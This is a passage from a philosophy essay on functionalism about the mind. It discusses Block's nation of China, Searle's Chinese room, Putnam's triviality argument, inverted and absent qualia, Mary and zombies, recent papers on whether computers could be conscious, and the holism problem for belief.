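The example counts most directly against machine-state functionalism, because the citizens carry out a machine table. But it also threatens analytic functionalism if the system's states have the causes and effects that common sense assigns to pain, belief and so on. Identifying pain with the occupant of the role, as Lewis does, doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Whatever state makes the artificial body wince would be pain for that system, just as inflated foot cavities are pain for Martians. Lewis was willing to deny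 that a creature could be in pain if it was mad, alien and the only one of its kind, but the Chinese system isn't mad, since its state has pain's usual causes and effects.

Psychofunctionalists have a better reply. A system can match you in every way that common sense describes without fitting the theories of scientific psychology, and they can deny that such a system has a mind. Block accepted that if someone built a system that did fit every true psychological theory about you, there would be good reason to credit it with beliefs and memories, but he still doubted that it would have feelings.

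But psychofunctionalism is then chauvinist, Block's word for a theory that denies minds to things that have them. It would exclude the Martians who trade and make films with us if, say, they stored in memory what we work out afresh. He called the opposite fault, granting minds to things without them, liberalism. Psychofunctionalists could instead draw the roles from a universal psychology covering every creature with a mind. Block accepted that this would solve the problem if such a science were possible. But psychologists would first have to decide which creatures to include, and he saw no way of knowing yet whether they could do so on any reasonable basis.

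### Is the doubt a prejudice?

A functionalist can say that the Chinese system seems mindless to us only because it is so slow and spread out. People and events would be gone before it could notice them, and nobody could hold a conversation with it. Block replies by imagining intelligent beings who look almost motionless to us. When we speed up films of them, we find them talking to one another, and saying that they can understand us only by slowing down films of us. It would be strange to deny that they have minds because they are slow. Block also imagines people who send their brains away for cleaning and stay connected to them by radio, and the distance doesn't seem to make them any less conscious.

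These replies can help the functionalist too. If speed and distance don't matter, two of the most obvious differences between the Chinese system and a brain are no reason to deny that the system has a mind. A functionalist might add that brains don't look promising either, and Block asks whether "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is any more plausible than a crowd of little men as the basis of feeling. He answers that we know brains can be, because we have brains and feelings, but we have no such knowledge about the little men. The system's winces aren't good evidence of pain either, since someone designed it to wince when you would.

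Block also considers what he should say if X-rays showed thousands of trained fleas carrying out a machine table inside his own head. He might then have to admit that at least one such system has feelings. But he compares the question to asking someone who doubts that God exists what he would say if he turned out to be God. The doubter can agree that God would exist in that case and still doubt that God exists.

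This seems a fair defence of doubt, but it falls well short of showing that the Chinese system has no mind. Block also needs to claim that functionalists have no argument good enough to outweigh the doubt, and here he has a point against Lewis. Suppose we define pain as the cause of worry, and worry as the effect of pain. Someone could accept both definitions without accepting that pain is simply the cause of *something*. Even if we can define each mental word using the others, it doesn't follow that we can define them all without using any. When Lewis replaces "worry" with "some state that...", he turns a theory that is true only of creatures that worry into one that might be true of a nation with radios. Lewis's myth about the genius who invented mental states as a theory was supposed to explain why this change loses nothing, but someone impressed by Block's example will doubt that it loses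 nothing.

A functionalist could also exclude the Chinese system by decree. Putnam's rule about swarms of bees excludes things made of parts that could feel pain themselves, but whether it excludes the Chinese system depends on how the rule is read. If it applies only when all the parts have the right organization for a mind, it doesn't exclude the Chinese system, because the artificial body is one of the parts and has no mind. If it forbids even one part with a mind, it also excludes pregnant women. The most promising version forbids parts that both have minds and play a crucial role in giving the whole its organization.

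As a counterexample to this version, Block imagines a region of space where people smaller than electrons build fleets of tiny ships and fly them to imitate our elementary particles. You settle there, and after a few years of eating the local food and breathing the local air, your body consists mostly of these ships. Your nerve cells work as they always did, so you can presumably still feel pain, although your organization now depends on billions of pilots. Block also mentions patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to control epilepsy. Studies of these patients suggest that each half may have the organization of a thinking creature, so the rule might exclude nearly everyone.

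He conceded that someone could probably reword the rule to exclude the Chinese system and keep the space traveller, but thought this would be ad hoc. The reworded rule would also be an odd one for a functionalist to want. If two systems have the same organization and one lacks a mind because of what its parts are like, then organization isn't all that matters.

### Inputs, outputs and the economy of Bolivia

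Both faults reappear in the words for inputs and outputs, which Lewis's method keeps. If these words describe human bodies, the definition is chauvinist. Snakes have no arms or legs, and we can easily imagine intelligent creatures that handle objects and communicate by emitting strong magnetic fields. Describing inputs and outputs as nerve impulses also excludes anything without nerves.

A functionalist could avoid this by labelling the inputs and outputs only as "input 1", "output 1" and so on, without describing them. Any system with the right pattern of connections would then qualify. Block replies that a rich sheikh might take over Bolivia's economy and arrange its finances to match his own functional organization. Credits and debits would be the inputs and outputs, and quantities as contrived as "the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments" could serve as inner states. Block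 takes it as given that Bolivia's economy could not have mental states, however it was manipulated.

The natural response is to look for something in between. Lewis describes a kick by where a ball would have gone, which covers aliens with unfamiliar legs but not creatures with nothing to kick with. Listing every kind of body a mind could have wouldn't explain what those bodies have in common, and functionalists had already rejected identity theorists' lists of brain states for the same reason.

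Block thought that no physical description of inputs and outputs could work. In his example, a fire has left you so badly burned that you can communicate only through your brain waves. An exciting thought produces a pattern that your friends read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. They answer with bursts of electricity that affect your brain directly. Your brain activity is now part of your input and output devices. But functionalists had objected to the identity theory on the grounds that creatures with minds need have nothing physical in common in their brains. If they were right, creatures that communicate this way need have nothing physical in common in their inputs and outputs either.

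Block seems right to present this as a shift in the burden of proof rather than a refutation. The argument is only as strong as the case for multiple realizability it relies on, and Polger and Shapiro have given reasons to doubt that case. Lewis could also reply that the burned patient is a human being, and that in human beings states like hers *typically* cause the usual movements. To avoid this reply, Block would need a whole species that had never communicated in any other way. But such a species seems possible, and nobody has a description of inputs and outputs that clearly includes it and excludes Bolivia's economy.

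### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, which he published in 1980, resembles Block's hollow head with a single man inside. The man knows only English. People pass Chinese writing into the room, and he looks up the shapes in an English rulebook that tells him which other shapes to pass out. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he has no idea what any of the writing means. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either. His argument has three premises:

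1. A program is purely formal, in that its rules deal only with the shapes of symbols.
2. To understand a language is to know what its symbols mean.
3. Following rules about shapes is not enough for knowing what symbols mean.

It follows that running a program is not enough for understanding. The story of the room is there to support the third premise.

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the slips of paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But defenders of the reply can say that the man's head now contains two sets of states, one of which understands Chinese without his knowing it. If so, his sincere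 report that he doesn't understand Chinese is evidence about only the other set. Although this sounds extravagant, Block had already noted that one person might in principle fit two quite different functional descriptions, each good enough to justify talk of a mind, and that functionalists would have to decide what to say about it.

The *robot reply* adds cameras, arms and legs, so that the symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle answered that we could put the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives would then come from a camera, and some he passes out would move the robot's arms, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before. Searle also thought the reply conceded his point, because anyone who insists on cameras and arms has admitted that the program alone isn't enough for understanding.

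That was a damaging admission for the people Searle was attacking, but Armstrong and Lewis never held that a program was enough. Their theories require a toothache to be a state that decayed teeth cause, and the room has no such state, however well it answers questions about toothache. They could therefore agree with Searle about the room. If they disagreed with him, it would be about the robot, and that disagreement is much the same as the one about Block's hollow head.

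There is also a gap between the first premise and the conclusion. A program on paper is purely formal, but a machine running it goes through physical states that cause one another. David Chalmers compared this to a recipe, which is also only a string of symbols, even though the cake made from it can be crumbly. Searle's later work suggests an answer. He came to think that whether a physical thing is running a program depends on how somebody chooses to describe it, and he said that on the usual definition the wall behind him was running a word processor.

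### The rock and the drinks machine

Putnam gave his argument that every physical system realizes every finite automaton in *Representation and Reality* (1988). We can follow it with a machine that sells drinks for fifteen cents, takes only nickels and has a refund button:

| State | If someone inserts a nickel | If someone presses refund |
|---|---|---|
| A (nothing paid) | No output; go to B | No output; stay in A |
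| B (five cents paid) | No output; go to C | Return a nickel; go to A |
| C (ten cents paid) | Release a drink; go to A | Return two nickels; go to A |

A customer inserts a nickel every second, and the machine goes through A, B, C, A, B, C. Beside it lies a rock. Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same overall physical state twice, because its surroundings affect it all the time. So we can give the rock's states during these six seconds six different names, r1 to r6, and then choose some labels:

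| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
| Our label | A | B | C | A | B | C |

We use "A" to mean "r1 or r4", and define "B" and "C" similarly. Under these labels the rock has gone through the same states as the drinks machine. The laws of physics take the rock from r1 to r2, and therefore from A to B, so the match is more than a coincidence of timing. With enough states, we could do the same for a machine table that describes you.

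The rock doesn't take coins or release drinks, so we might insist on the right inputs and outputs as well. But Putnam argued that if we are free to label inner states as we like, anything with the right inputs and outputs will also have inner states that fit the table. Having a certain functional organization would then be the same as behaving in a certain way, so functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, and Block's look-up machine would think just as Aunt Bertha does.

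Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do, while the table also covers what would have happened otherwise. If the customer had pressed the refund button during second two, the machine would have gone from B to A. The rock would presumably have carried on to r3, which we have labelled C. And if the rock had been slightly warmer at the start, it might not have gone through any of the six states we named. Block had set the same requirement in 1978, saying that the Chinese system's organization depends on what it would have done with different inputs.

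Chalmers found that this isn't quite enough. Suppose an object contains something that changes steadily, like a clock, and something that stays at one setting but could have been at another, like a dial. If an automaton takes no inputs, we can match different dial settings to its different starting states, and all the "what if" statements about the automaton will then be true of the object. So he also required the states to have the right parts. A person's overall state might include thirst, a headache and a belief about the weather. A physical system has the same organization only if a separate part of it corresponds to each of these and each part affects the others as it should, whatever states they are in, which we have no reason to expect of a rock.

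Lewis can answer Putnam's triviality argument much as he could answer the Newman objection. The states in his theory have to *cause* wincing, and "r1 or r4" plainly isn't a natural state.

Even when all the "what if" statements about a system are true, we can still label its states in different ways. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with two inputs that outputs five volts if both inputs are at five volts, and zero volts otherwise. If five volts means "true", the device computes "and". If five volts means "false", the same device computes "or". This is more awkward for the view that a mental state is a computation than for the view that it is a causal role, because the device has the same causes and effects whichever way we read it.

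### Computers

Several recent papers apply these arguments to the question whether a digital computer could be conscious. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, holds that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. As Campero and colleagues explain his view, living things have to keep regulating their own physiology, and this regulation runs through every level of the body, so there is no dividing line like the one between software and hardware. That conflicts with the claim that running the right program is enough, but it needn't conflict with functionalism. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report of which Seth is a co-author, point out that a functionalist may count effects on hormones as part of the role of pain. (An analytic functionalist could hardly do so, since hormones don't appear in the platitudes.)

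Chandaria and colleagues also discuss a remark they trace to Searle, that a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. They answer that a simulated calculator really does add. The remark therefore counts against simulated minds only if minds are like hurricanes rather than calculators, which is the question in dispute.

Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections to digital consciousness, but leave out Block's nation of China and the Chinese room because each could support more than one conclusion. The nation of China might show that no system engineered to compute could be conscious, or only that the timing and spacing of a system's parts matter. They include the triviality argument and a worry that Chalmers's reply doesn't remove. What a system computes depends partly on what it *would* have done, but whether it is conscious now seems to depend only on what is happening in it now.

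Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that the triviality argument works against anyone who lets an observer choose the labels for a system's states. They require an organization that the system has whatever we call its states, and that shows up when someone interferes with its parts. In their view, a way of dividing the system into states, unlike a label, can be wrong about what such interference would do.

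In a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), Kanai and Ma reply to the worry about what a system would have done. They count a fact about what it would have done only when that fact depends on parts that are helping to produce its present state, so idle machinery makes no difference. They then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organization, two systems with the same organization have the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They think that many systems like the nation of China would lack the right organization, but that strangeness would be no reason to deny that a system that had it was conscious. Someone who shares Block's doubt will reject the assumption that consciousness depends only on organization.

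## Felt quality: can a role capture what pain is like?

People who doubt that the nation of China could have a toothache mostly doubt that anything would hurt. The hurt is the felt quality of an ache, or what it is like to have one. Philosophers also call such qualities "qualia", though different writers mean different things by the word. In its least controversial sense, it covers whatever makes experiences feel alike or different. For example, seeing a strawberry is more like seeing a tomato than like seeing a cucumber.

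Most objections to functionalism about felt quality have the same form. The causal role of a toothache is a set of relations to things like tooth decay, the wish for relief and groans. The way the ache feels doesn't seem to be a relation to anything. So it seems that the feeling could be different, or missing, while every relation stayed the same. If so, there is more to an ache than its role. Some versions of the objection allow that the feeling is something physical in the brain, so they count only against functionalism. Others, if they succeed, refute every kind of materialism.

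### The inverted spectrum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces the best-known version to John Locke, who suggested in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Suppose ripe tomatoes have always given Henry's dentist the sort of experience that cucumbers give Henry, and vice versa. She learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, as he did, so she uses it exactly as he does.

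Functionalists can accept that two people might behave alike and differ in mind, since they made this objection to behaviourism themselves. Henry and the dentist are a problem for functionalism only if they also match in the causal relations among their inner states. Block described identical twins, one of whom has colour-inverting lenses in his eyes from birth. They grow up normally and are functionally equivalent at twenty-one, but it is natural to think that grass looks to one as fire hydrants look to the other. Nothing similar seems possible for beliefs. If Henry thinks that the chemist is open and the dentist closed, and his neighbour thinks the reverse, in some circumstances they will go to different places.

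Human colour experience is asymmetrical, however, so an inversion might be detectable. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, presents the philosopher C. L. Hardin's argument from colour science. The most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person whose yellow and blue were swapped would find a blueberry lighter than a lemon. People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, and yellow turns brown when it darkens, while dark blue still looks blue. Campbell (2000), in *Physicalism, qualia inversion, and affective states*, adds that colours are tied to emotions. If the emotions were swapped too, the person's behaviour would probably show it.

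The vision scientist Stephen Palmer answered that one could swap only red with green, or swap black with white as well as blue with yellow. Justin Broackes replied that vivid red and vivid green also differ in lightness, so even the red-green swap would require swapping black with white, which people would notice.

These findings suggest that much of what seems private about a colour experience depends on its relations to other colour experiences, which a role can include. But the findings are about humans, and functionalists make a claim about every possible creature that sees colours. Block therefore imagined people very like us whose colour experiences lack the asymmetries, and thought functionalists could hardly say that our experiences are functional states but theirs are not. To rule out such people, David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argued that every possible range of experienced qualities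 must be asymmetrical, which is a much stronger claim than anything colour science shows about humans.

Someone might still doubt that inversion makes sense if nobody could detect it. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, answered with the case of George, whose colour experience changes in three stages. Divide the spectrum into six bands, A to F. One day George reports that A and F have changed places. His behaviour supports him, because he now easily distinguishes some shades near the edge of band A that he used to confuse, and confuses others that he used to distinguish. Later B and E change places, and finally C and D. After the last change, George again finds the same colours similar as everyone else does, but he says that each colour looks as its opposite used to look. We have evidence for each stage, so we have evidence for the whole inversion. If a person can become inverted,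 it is hard to see why someone couldn't be inverted from birth. (Daniel Dennett has questioned stories of this type, on the grounds that the person might instead be misremembering how things used to look.)

### Switched pigments

There may even be real cases. Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in *Pseudonormal Vision* (1996) that accepted theories about colour blindness predict them. Of the retinal cells called cones, L cones respond most to long wavelengths of light and M cones to middle wavelengths, because each kind normally has its own pigment. The visual system compares their outputs, and signals red if the L cones respond more strongly and green if the M cones do. In some people with red-green colour blindness, the L cones contain the M pigment, and in others the M cones contain the L pigment. Either way, the outputs match, so red and green look the same.

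A man with both abnormalities would have each pigment in the wrong kind of cone. He could tell tomatoes from cucumbers, but a tomato would make his visual system produce the signal that a cucumber produces in other people. By one estimate, about 14 in 10,000 males are like this, although nobody has identified such a man. Nida-Rümelin concluded that it counts against a theory of mind to rule out in advance a hypothesis that vision scientists take seriously.

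In *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, Ross (1999) accepts that the pigments are switched but not that the experiences are. The biology supports switched experiences only if colour experience depends only on what happens inside the perceiver. Some functionalists, such as Fred Dretske, hold that it depends partly on the objects that cause it. They can say that this man's visual system uses the opposite signal for red, and that tomatoes look the same to him as to everyone else. Nida-Rümelin finds this mysterious, because the brain has no access to the light that caused the signal. Ross replies that her objection assumes the point in dispute.

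Block designed another case, Inverted Earth, partly to challenge functionalists who include outside objects in the role. On this planet everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth, and people use colour words in reverse. You arrive with colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, so a green tomato looks to you as red ones did at home, and the locals call it "red". Block argues that after fifty years among them you would mean green by "red", and would correctly believe that the tomato is green. The relations between your experiences and the world would then have changed, although you would never have noticed a change in how tomatoes look. Dretske can answer that what an experience represents depends on what it evolved to detect, which moving to another planet does not alter. But a functionalism that relies on evolutionary history is far from the platitudes about seeing red.

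Lewis's account of the madman suggests a simpler way to deal with the switched pigments. When this man looks at a tomato, he is in the state that green things cause in people generally. If he is a rare exception, that state is still the sensation of green, so Lewis can allow that the man is inverted. Oddly, though, the verdict depends on his being rare. If half of humanity had switched pigments, Lewis might have to count two populations and say that tomatoes look red to both.

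### What Shoemaker conceded

Shoemaker accepted that inversion is possible and asked how much functionalists would lose by accepting it. He agreed that they could not define a particular felt quality by its role, because a different quality could play the same role in someone else. But he thought they could define similarity in quality between experiences. Roughly, two experiences are similar in quality if they tend to make the person having them believe that the things he is looking at are alike.

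On this account, seeing something as blue partly consists in being in whatever qualitative state blue things normally produce in you. The definition requires some quality but doesn't specify which one, so the dentist and Henry can both see the tomato as red even though it looks different to each of them.

Shoemaker offered this as a compromise between behaviourists and their opponents. Behaviourists thought that the connection between mental states and behaviour was part of what mental words mean, which he found most plausible for beliefs and desires. Their opponents thought the connection was a fact that could have been otherwise, which he granted for particular felt qualities.

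The compromise works better for colours than for pain. People can readily agree that a tomato looks red to the dentist even if it looks to her the way cucumbers look to Henry, because "red" is primarily a word for objects such as tomatoes. But if a state with the whole role of pain felt to her the way warm sunshine feels to Henry, most people would say she was not in pain, however much she groaned. Block and Fodor mentioned the alternative, that pains might feel quite different to different creatures, but worried that if a pain need not have any particular feel, it might not need to have a feel at all.

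### Pain that doesn't hurt

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, borrowed the name "ersatz pain" for a state that plays the whole role of pain but has no felt quality. If ersatz pain is possible, then having the role isn't enough for being in pain. Shoemaker argued that it is impossible. A pain normally makes its owner believe that he is in a state that feels a certain way, and a state with the same role would produce the same belief. With what right, then, could anyone reject the suggestion that his own pains are ersatz? His argument runs as follows:

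1. If a state without felt quality could have exactly the same causes and effects as pain, then the felt quality of pain makes no difference to what pain does.
2. We can't know about a feature of our mental states that makes no difference to what they do.
3. We do know that our pains have a felt quality.
4. So no state without felt quality could have exactly the same causes and effects as pain.

Block rejected the first premise. A hydraulic computer could work by the flow of a fluid, and an electrical computer could go through matching states without any fluid. The fluid still makes a difference to the hydraulic computer, which would stop working if someone drained it. In the same way, the hurt of a toothache may be what makes Henry groan, even if something else could play the same role in another creature.

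Shoemaker could weaken the first premise to the claim that *some* state without felt quality could do what pain does. Block accepts this, but he thinks Shoemaker would then be assuming what he has to prove, because the second premise would have to be that we can't know about any feature for which there could be a substitute.

Block's comparison seems right about causes, but it doesn't completely remove Shoemaker's worry about knowledge. Someone who saw only a computer's screen could not tell whether fluid or electricity was driving it. If Henry would believe that his tooth hurts even with ersatz pain, he seems similarly unable to tell whether his pain is real. Block can say that Henry's belief still counts as knowledge because a real hurt causes it, just as seeing a tree gives us knowledge of it even though a perfect hallucination would convince us equally well. Many people will find this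 reply inadequate, because they think they know their own pains better than they know trees.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued for a more modest conclusion than Shoemaker's. He granted that ersatz pain may be logically possible, but thought the laws of nature rule it out. In his view, any system that matches a conscious brain's organization in enough detail will have the same experiences.

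Suppose this is false, and a silicon copy of Chalmers with the same organization would feel nothing. We can imagine a series of cases between them in which chips replace more and more of his neurons, each doing exactly what the neuron it replaced did. Along the series, experience either fades gradually or vanishes all at once, so that a single neuron makes the difference between a rich inner life and none. Chalmers thinks sudden disappearance is very implausible, because it would need a sharp break unlike anything else in the laws of nature.

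If experience fades, it will be faint for someone halfway along the series. Chalmers calls him Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Because Joe's organization is the same as Chalmers's, he says that the players' shirts are bright red and yellow and complains of a throbbing headache. But he experiences only a dull pink and the mildest twinge. Joe is thinking clearly and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that the chips leave experience unchanged.

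A second story, about "dancing" experience, deals with inversion. If the silicon copy sees blue where Chalmers sees red, then somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. In the story, the silicon version of that tenth is built into a person's head as a backup circuit with a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple in front of him goes from looking red to looking blue, or back again. Yet he notices nothing, because his organization is the same as if nobody had touched the switch.

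John Searle suggested that the patient might notice the change and listen in horror as his own voice says that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for the horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the replaced neurons did.

The weakest premise is that a rational, attentive being could not be so wrong about its own experience. Chalmers points out that people's judgements about their experience are generally reliable, and that the exceptions, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, have impaired reasoning. But all of these people have brains made of neurons, so they can't show what would happen if chips replaced the neurons. Joe's judgements stay the same because Chalmers takes judgement to depend on organization. Someone who thinks that feeling depends on biology would expect Joe's feelings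 to change while his judgements stayed the same. The stories do show that anyone who holds this view has to accept that a rational, attentive person could be as wrong about his own experience as Joe is.

Even if Chalmers is right, he has not shown that pain is a role. Organization and experience might be two different things connected by a law of nature, and he holds a view of this sort.

### Mary and the zombies

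Frank Jackson's argument about Mary, from 1982, needs no strange creatures with our organization. As Nida-Rümelin (1995), in *What Mary Couldn't Know*, retells it, Mary knows everything about the neurophysiology of colour vision but has always lived in black-and-white surroundings. Then she leaves and sees colours for the first time. The argument has three steps:

1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical and functional facts about seeing red.
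2. When she first sees something red, she learns a new fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that is neither physical nor functional.

We could tell the same story about a physiologist who knew everything about toothache and had never felt pain. Mary's case adds something to the inverted spectrum because it concerns ordinary experience. The objection isn't that some other creature could have the role without the feeling, but that a complete knowledge of the role would not tell you what the feeling is. (Jackson later gave up the argument.)

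Chalmers's zombies are creatures that match us molecule for molecule but have no felt qualities. His argument, which descends from one that Descartes gave for the distinction between mind and body, is this:

1. We can conceive of zombies, clearly and in detail, without finding a contradiction.
2. Whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. So zombies are possible.
4. If zombies are possible, the physical and functional facts about us don't guarantee that we feel anything, and materialism is false.

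The nation of China differs from us physically, so a materialist can say that feeling needs brain chemistry as well as organization. The materialist can't say this about zombies, because they have the same brain chemistry as we do. This is consistent with Chalmers's argument about chips, because he thinks zombies could exist only if the laws of nature were different.

Joseph Levine drew a weaker conclusion from the same considerations. He argued that, even if zombies are impossible, we cannot deduce how an experience feels from a physical or functional description of it, whereas we can deduce facts about water from chemistry. He called this an explanatory gap.

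### Denying that we can conceive of it

How functionalists can reply depends on where they think roles come from. Analytic functionalists hold that the role gives the word "pain" its meaning. On their view, it is a contradiction to say that something has everything that plays the role of pain but isn't in pain. They must therefore say that people who think they are conceiving of zombies, or of ersatz pain, are mistaken.

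According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some functionalists say that zombies, creatures that function as we do but feel nothing, seem conceivable because our imagination is limited. The role of even a simple pain is too complicated to keep in mind all at once, so people imagine a creature with part of the role and notice that it might feel nothing. Stephen Yablo has suggested that zombies may come to seem inconceivable as knowledge grows, just as we now can't conceive of H<sub>2</sub>O without water.

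An analytic functionalist can define pain's role using only what people already know about pain. Block's example is the taste of tannin, which wine drinkers recognize at once, though few people know anything about its typical causes and effects. Other sensations have causes and effects that nobody understands. Two such sensations could feel quite different and yet fit the same platitudes. A more detailed role would distinguish them, but the extra detail would have to come from science, so it would not be part of what "pain" or "taste" means. Some faint but distinctive twinges also seem to have no typical causes or effects at all.

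Lewis had a separate answer to the argument about Mary. He accepted that she gains something when she sees red, but said that it is the ability to imagine, remember and recognize red, not knowledge of a fact. This explains why no lecture could have taught her what seeing red is like, just as no lecture can teach someone to ride a bicycle.

Mary surely gains these abilities, but she seems to gain something more. While she looks at an exact shade of red, she knows what it is like to see it, even if an hour later she could neither picture it nor tell it from similar shades. She might also wonder whether tomatoes look the same to other people as they now do to her. That seems to be a question about facts, and being unable to answer it doesn't seem like lacking a skill.

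### Denying that it is possible

A psychofunctionalist doesn't claim that roles give mental words their meanings, so he can agree that zombies are conceivable while denying that they are possible. One argument for this denial is an analogy from physics. Someone who had never heard of molecules could conceive of heat without moving molecules, but it doesn't follow that such heat is possible.

Kripke had argued that pain is different, because whatever feels like pain *is* pain. So many materialists now rely on a special feature of our concepts of experience, which philosophers call phenomenal concepts. When Henry thinks of his ache as *this* feeling, he uses a concept he has because he has had aches. It picks out the ache directly, without describing its causes or effects. A scientist can pick out the same state with a concept from neuroscience or psychology. We can't tell from the concepts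 alone that they apply to the same state, so we can always conceive of the ache without the state the scientist describes, or the reverse, even if neither could exist without the other.

This also accounts for Mary's case. When she first sees red, she acquires a new concept of a state she already knew about under a scientific description. She learns a fact in the sense that she can think something new, but the state that makes her thought true is a physical or functional one that her textbooks already described.

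The reply depends on its defenders' claim that a phenomenal concept picks out the ache without relying on some further, non-physical property. If the concept did rely on such a property, namely the hurt, Max Black's objection to Smart would return. Nobody has shown that this kind of reference is impossible, but many philosophers doubt that it accounts for how much we seem to know about a pain just by having it.

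Phenomenal concepts are a particular problem for anyone who wants to keep what was right in behaviourism. If "pain" expresses a concept that people get from feeling pain and that involves no causes or effects, then that concept doesn't include pain's tendency to make people wince. Perhaps the word expresses two concepts, one public and one private. A child learns the public one by grazing a knee and being comforted by a parent, and gets the private one just from feeling the pain. On that view, Armstrong and Lewis gave a reasonable account of the public concept, and their critics have been thinking of the private one.

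### Denying the quality

Illusionists reject the assumption, shared by all of these arguments, that there are qualities of the sort Mary is supposed to discover and zombies are supposed to lack. They hold that people believe in such qualities because of an illusion or a confusion. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett began with the everyday idea of "the ways things seem to us", such as how a glass of milk looks at sunset, but he attacked the more ambitious idea of qualities that are private, impossible to describe, independent of relations to anything else, and directly present to the mind.

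Someone who denies that there are such qualities can still accept that toothaches hurt, if a role could include hurting. The functionalist then has to explain why we are so strongly inclined to believe in something more than the role. Functionalists are well equipped to do this, because it means explaining what causes a belief.

The usual objection to illusionism is that the idea of an illusion makes no sense when applied to pain. A stick in water can look bent and be straight, but, as Levine puts the idea in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, conscious states have no such distinction between how they appear and how they are. If it seems to Henry that his tooth hurts, then it hurts. An illusionist can reply that Henry is right that it hurts and wrong only about what hurting is. This reply is consistent, but to accept it, people would have to give up a belief about their own pains that many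 hold more firmly than any premise in the arguments for functionalism.

### A feeling combined with a role

Block suggested that felt states such as pain might have two components, a functional state and a felt quality, and that the quality "might be identified with a physico-chemical state" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The nation of China could then have the functional component of pain without the feeling. Henry and the dentist could share the functional component of seeing red but differ in its felt quality.

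Block had a further reason for separating felt qualities from functional roles. He thought psychologists explain the mind by dividing it into simple mechanisms, whose inner workings they leave to physiologists. If felt qualities belong to those inner workings, even a complete psychology would leave them out, and psychofunctionalists would have no role to identify them with. Shoemaker also held that particular colour qualities are neural properties.

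Block's proposal makes the Martian harder to account for. If the hurt of Henry's toothache is a chemical state of his brain, a Martian with only hydraulic cavities doesn't have that hurt. He might have another unpleasant quality, but then we need to explain what makes both qualities unpleasant, and the obvious explanations depend on what they make people want and do. Zombies are also a problem, since they have the same chemistry as us. So anyone who adopts the proposal as a form of materialism still needs to appeal to phenomenal concepts, or find some other reason to deny that zombies are possible.

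Occupant functionalism may seem to have the same advantages without the extra component. On the role view, pain has nothing besides its role that could be the feeling. But if Henry's pain is the firing of his C-fibres, it has a nature besides its role, and the way it feels could be part of that nature. Two people could then feel different things because different states occupy the same role in them, as the inverted spectrum requires.

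This helps to explain how feelings can differ, but not why a creature feels anything. Lewis counted whatever occupies the pain role as pain and agreed that pain is a feeling, so he has to say that the Chinese system hurts if one of its states plays the whole role. Block drew a related distinction in a footnote, between a state that we merely *pick out* by its role and one that *consists* in having the role. The firing of C-fibres is the first sort of state. But whether a creature hurts depends on whether it has the property of *being in pain*, which for Lewis consists in having a state with the right role. An occupant functionalist could deny that the Chinese system hurts by also requiring the occupant to have a certain inner nature, but that would mean accepting Block's proposal and giving up the claim that the role is enough.

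## Belief, meaning and self-knowledge

Functionalists have less trouble explaining how beliefs feel than how aches feel. Whatever it is like to believe that the chemist is open, the belief seems to consist mostly in what a person concludes from it and where they go. But beliefs are also about things, and they can be true or false, reasonable or foolish. It isn't obvious that a causal role can account for this. People also usually know what they feel and believe without observing their own behaviour, which behaviourists found hard to explain.

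### One altered link

Lewis avoided the circularity objection by defining mental states together. The drawback is that each state's definition depends on all the others, a feature philosophers call holism.

The toy theory of pain has six links. The first three connect pain with skin damage, wincing and the desire for relief, and the other three involve the belief that one is injured. Suppose Henry's states fit all six, but his dentist has seen so much pain without injury that her own pain no longer makes her believe she is injured. If the definition requires every link, no three states in the dentist realize the theory, so she has no pain, no desire for relief and no belief that she is injured, even when she sees blood on her arm.

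The full theory would have far more links, and hardly anyone would fit them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Stephen Stich and Putnam considered this a serious problem for every version of functionalism. For example, if the role of pain includes complicated beliefs, animals without those beliefs can't share our pains, and people who can't feel pain can't share some of our beliefs.

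Lewis can deal with the dentist as he dealt with the madman. Her state is the one that plays the pain role in human beings generally, so it is pain even though it lacks one of the usual effects. This doesn't help with a whole species, such as dogs. Suppose injury puts a dog into a state that makes it flinch and want relief, but dogs have no beliefs about being injured. Then only the first three links hold.

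One reply is that a creature's states need only fit the theory approximately. But the dog would still not count as being in pain if five of the six links were required. Requiring only three would include the dog, but also a woman who has never felt pain and learns of her injuries from X-ray reports. Reading a report makes her believe that she is injured, and this belief and her wish to heal make her keep the limb still. Those are three links, so the theory would wrongly count her as being in pain whenever she read such a report.

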